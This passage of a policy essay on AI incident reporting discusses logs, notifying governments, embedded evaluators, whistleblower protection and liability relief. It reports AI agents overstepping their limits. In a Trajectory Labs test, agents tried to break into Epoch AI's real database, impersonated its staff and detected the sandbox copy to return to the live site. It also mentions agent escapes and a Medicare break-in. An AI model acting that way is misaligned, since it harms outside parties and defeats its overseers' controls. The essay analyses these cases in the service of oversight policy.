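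But the voluntary channels have a weak record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that voluntary reporting under-represents developers' own failures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share some information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they were using the agreement.

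The workload also looks manageable. If developers filed 20,000 near-miss reports a year and each took half an hour to read, a regulator would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff, to read them all. Finding the 20 that matter would be harder, so the regulator could have developers report serious incidents individually and near misses in a monthly batch with a standard format.

Even a large number of incident reports can mislead readers. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double, AI systems may be failing more often, or companies may be using them more or detecting more problems. Developers could help by stating how many test runs they searched, because forty escapes in a million runs is ten times the rate of forty in ten million.

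A company could hide a serious incident in the monthly batch under a dull description. It could also decide that an event created no "reasonably foreseeable" risk, the phrase the federal agencies use, and leave it out. If the company's logs still exist, spot checks against them would catch some of this.

### Keeping logs and searching them

Without logs, a company can't find an old incident and an investigator can't prove that anybody hid it. Logs matter more for AI incidents than for most others because an AI system may behave differently under the same conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this makes incidents difficult to reproduce.

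The federal practices are at their most detailed here. They advise developers to:

- keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct what an agent did and its recorded reasoning
- stop agents from reaching the logs or the software that monitors them
- preserve the model's weights and test environment, and any actions that the controls blocked, as far as an investigation needs them
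- have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with AI models from a different family
- look for similar agents that may have done the same thing

NIST also plans to examine how its general guidance on managing logs should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Victims need to keep records too. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against the logs of the system it entered, which the agent did not write. OpenAI took about 12 weeks to send a warning. A victim that deletes its logs after 60 days would no longer have the ones needed for this check.

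Requiring companies to keep logs doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare break-in for weeks before looking at it. A regulator could require companies to search a random sample of runs, which would work for common problems. If one run in 100,000 contains an escape, a sample of 300,000 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a single break-in among billions of runs. A company would have to search all its network records for connections its agents weren't supposed to make to find something that rare.

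A company could get around the duty by recording less, or by deleting records early and citing privacy. The privacy argument is sometimes genuine, since logs may contain users' conversations. The National Law Review warns that the federal advice may conflict with duties to minimise personal data. A law could resolve this by setting a minimum retention period for records of what agents did during training and testing, which seldom need to include customers' private messages.

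### Telling both governments at once

If a developer has to report an incident to its home government and the affected governments at the same time, the affected governments don't have to rely on the home government to pass the report on. The home government also can't protect a national champion by withholding the report.

The federal practices advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. The final practice recommends telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But under these practices, a foreign government would get the same notice as any website owner whose systems were compromised.

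An incident in October 2026 suggests why telling the other party matters. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they identified the copy and returned to the real site twice.

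The two organisations published their accounts on the same day, though nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each was candid because it knew the other would publish. Both also had reputations to protect, as he admits, and this is a single case. But the case fits the earlier model of a company's decision, in which a higher chance of exposure makes silence less attractive.

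Requiring developers to notify affected governments would miss many incidents. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. In the rest, there was presumably no affected government to notify, so officials would have needed a report to the home government to learn of them.

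A company could technically comply by sending a vague email about a "vulnerability" to a public inbox. Each government can make that harder by naming an office that takes such reports at any hour and by requiring the notice to state that an AI agent was involved and what it did. A company may not know whose system its agent entered. It could then tell its own government at once and the affected government as soon as it finds out which one that is.

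Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October that willing countries run a pilot with common incident categories and a secure way to exchange reports, including reports of near misses. He pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI models also see failures and need not wait for developers to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The pilot would help countries understand each other's reports, but it would not require developers to file any.

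### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider with access to a developer's systems can notice incidents that its staff missed and contradict managers who play incidents down. The UK AI Security Institute reported the unauthorised actions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 because the institute was running the test.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. The pledges are voluntary, and it is unclear whether either company has yet given evaluators the access it promised. It is also unclear whether an evaluator who found an unreported incident could report it to a government without the company's permission. If not, the company could still conceal the incident.

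The federal practices recommend that independent external auditors assess a developer's controls and its ability to detect incidents. Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

That check addresses auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit. Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA, and an AI auditor who wants next year's contract is in a similar position. Mint's *AI oversight* recommends Britain's institute for the job because it has no commercial conflict of interest. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American equivalent gets $10 million. A government institute can still be reluctant to upset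 a national champion, though a British one has less reason to protect an American company.

A developer could also hide incidents from its evaluators by limiting what they see. It might give them full access to finished models but none to training runs, where the Medicare break-in may have happened. Evaluators would be better able to find incidents if they had direct access to the logs and the right to choose which runs to examine.

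### Employees who can report

Employees know about most of the incidents their company detects. At OpenAI, some eventually told journalists about the 2023 intrusion and the German wiki. A protected channel could let employees tell officials sooner.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. A promise not to criticise a company does not clearly forbid reporting to a regulator, but an employee with most of her savings in the company's shares might not want to risk it.

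That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about other terms in OpenAI's agreements, according to the Washington Post. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, but an AI agent's escape from its test environment may not involve a securities violation.

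Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

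SB 53 might not have protected an OpenAI employee who told the attorney general about the Medicare break-in, because the incident fell far short of a catastrophic risk and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. The law also does not list foreign governments among the protected recipients, so an engineer who warned Canberra directly would have had to find protection elsewhere.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Employers could not make workers sign these rights away.

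The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. If this Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January 2027, the next one will have to start again. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, though he says this is less clear than for other AI measures.

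A company that wanted to defeat whistleblower protection could restrict knowledge of an incident to five people, which would make the source of an anonymous report easier to identify. It could also keep each team's information so narrow that nobody has reasonable grounds to believe anything serious has happened.

### Candour and punishment

Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, says the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they fear that reporting them will automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. He says policy should above all maximise rapid disclosure (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). His colleague Chris Parker suggests learning from product recalls, where companies also discover defects that customers and regulators can't see.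 Recalls are a mixed precedent, though, as GM's delay showed.

Liability relief can encourage companies to report, but it can also excuse carelessness. If a report removes the penalty for the incident itself, a developer could let its agents escape every month, report each case promptly and never pay for better controls. The people whose systems the agents damaged would have good reason to object.

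A narrower kind of relief would protect the report and leave the conduct open to punishment. Officials could not use what the company told them as evidence for a fine, but they could still fine it on the strength of logs, witnesses or a victim's records. Victims could still sue. This gives companies less comfort than a full amnesty, because a report tells investigators where to look, and some companies would presumably stay silent as a result. A government that most wants early warning might add a reduced fine for reports that arrive before anyone else has noticed. Aviation's confidential reporting likewise offers pilots relief only for inadvertent violations. (The US relief of November 2026 is only for the victims of AI attacks.)

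An Independent Australia commentary distinguishes organisations that find, contain, report and fix a problem, which should get credit, from those that suppress evidence. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves out companies that never look for problems, and heavy penalties for hiding incidents make not looking more attractive.

A separate penalty for failing to search could remove the advantage of not knowing about an incident, but it might have to be large. In the earlier example, a company facing a high sanction for concealment was $26 million better off if it never discovered the incident. If auditors had a 50% chance of noticing that it hadn't searched, the fine would have to exceed $52 million plus twice the cost of the search. The American state laws cap fines at $3 million. At that level, letting auditors search the logs themselves would probably do more than the fine to remove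 the advantage.
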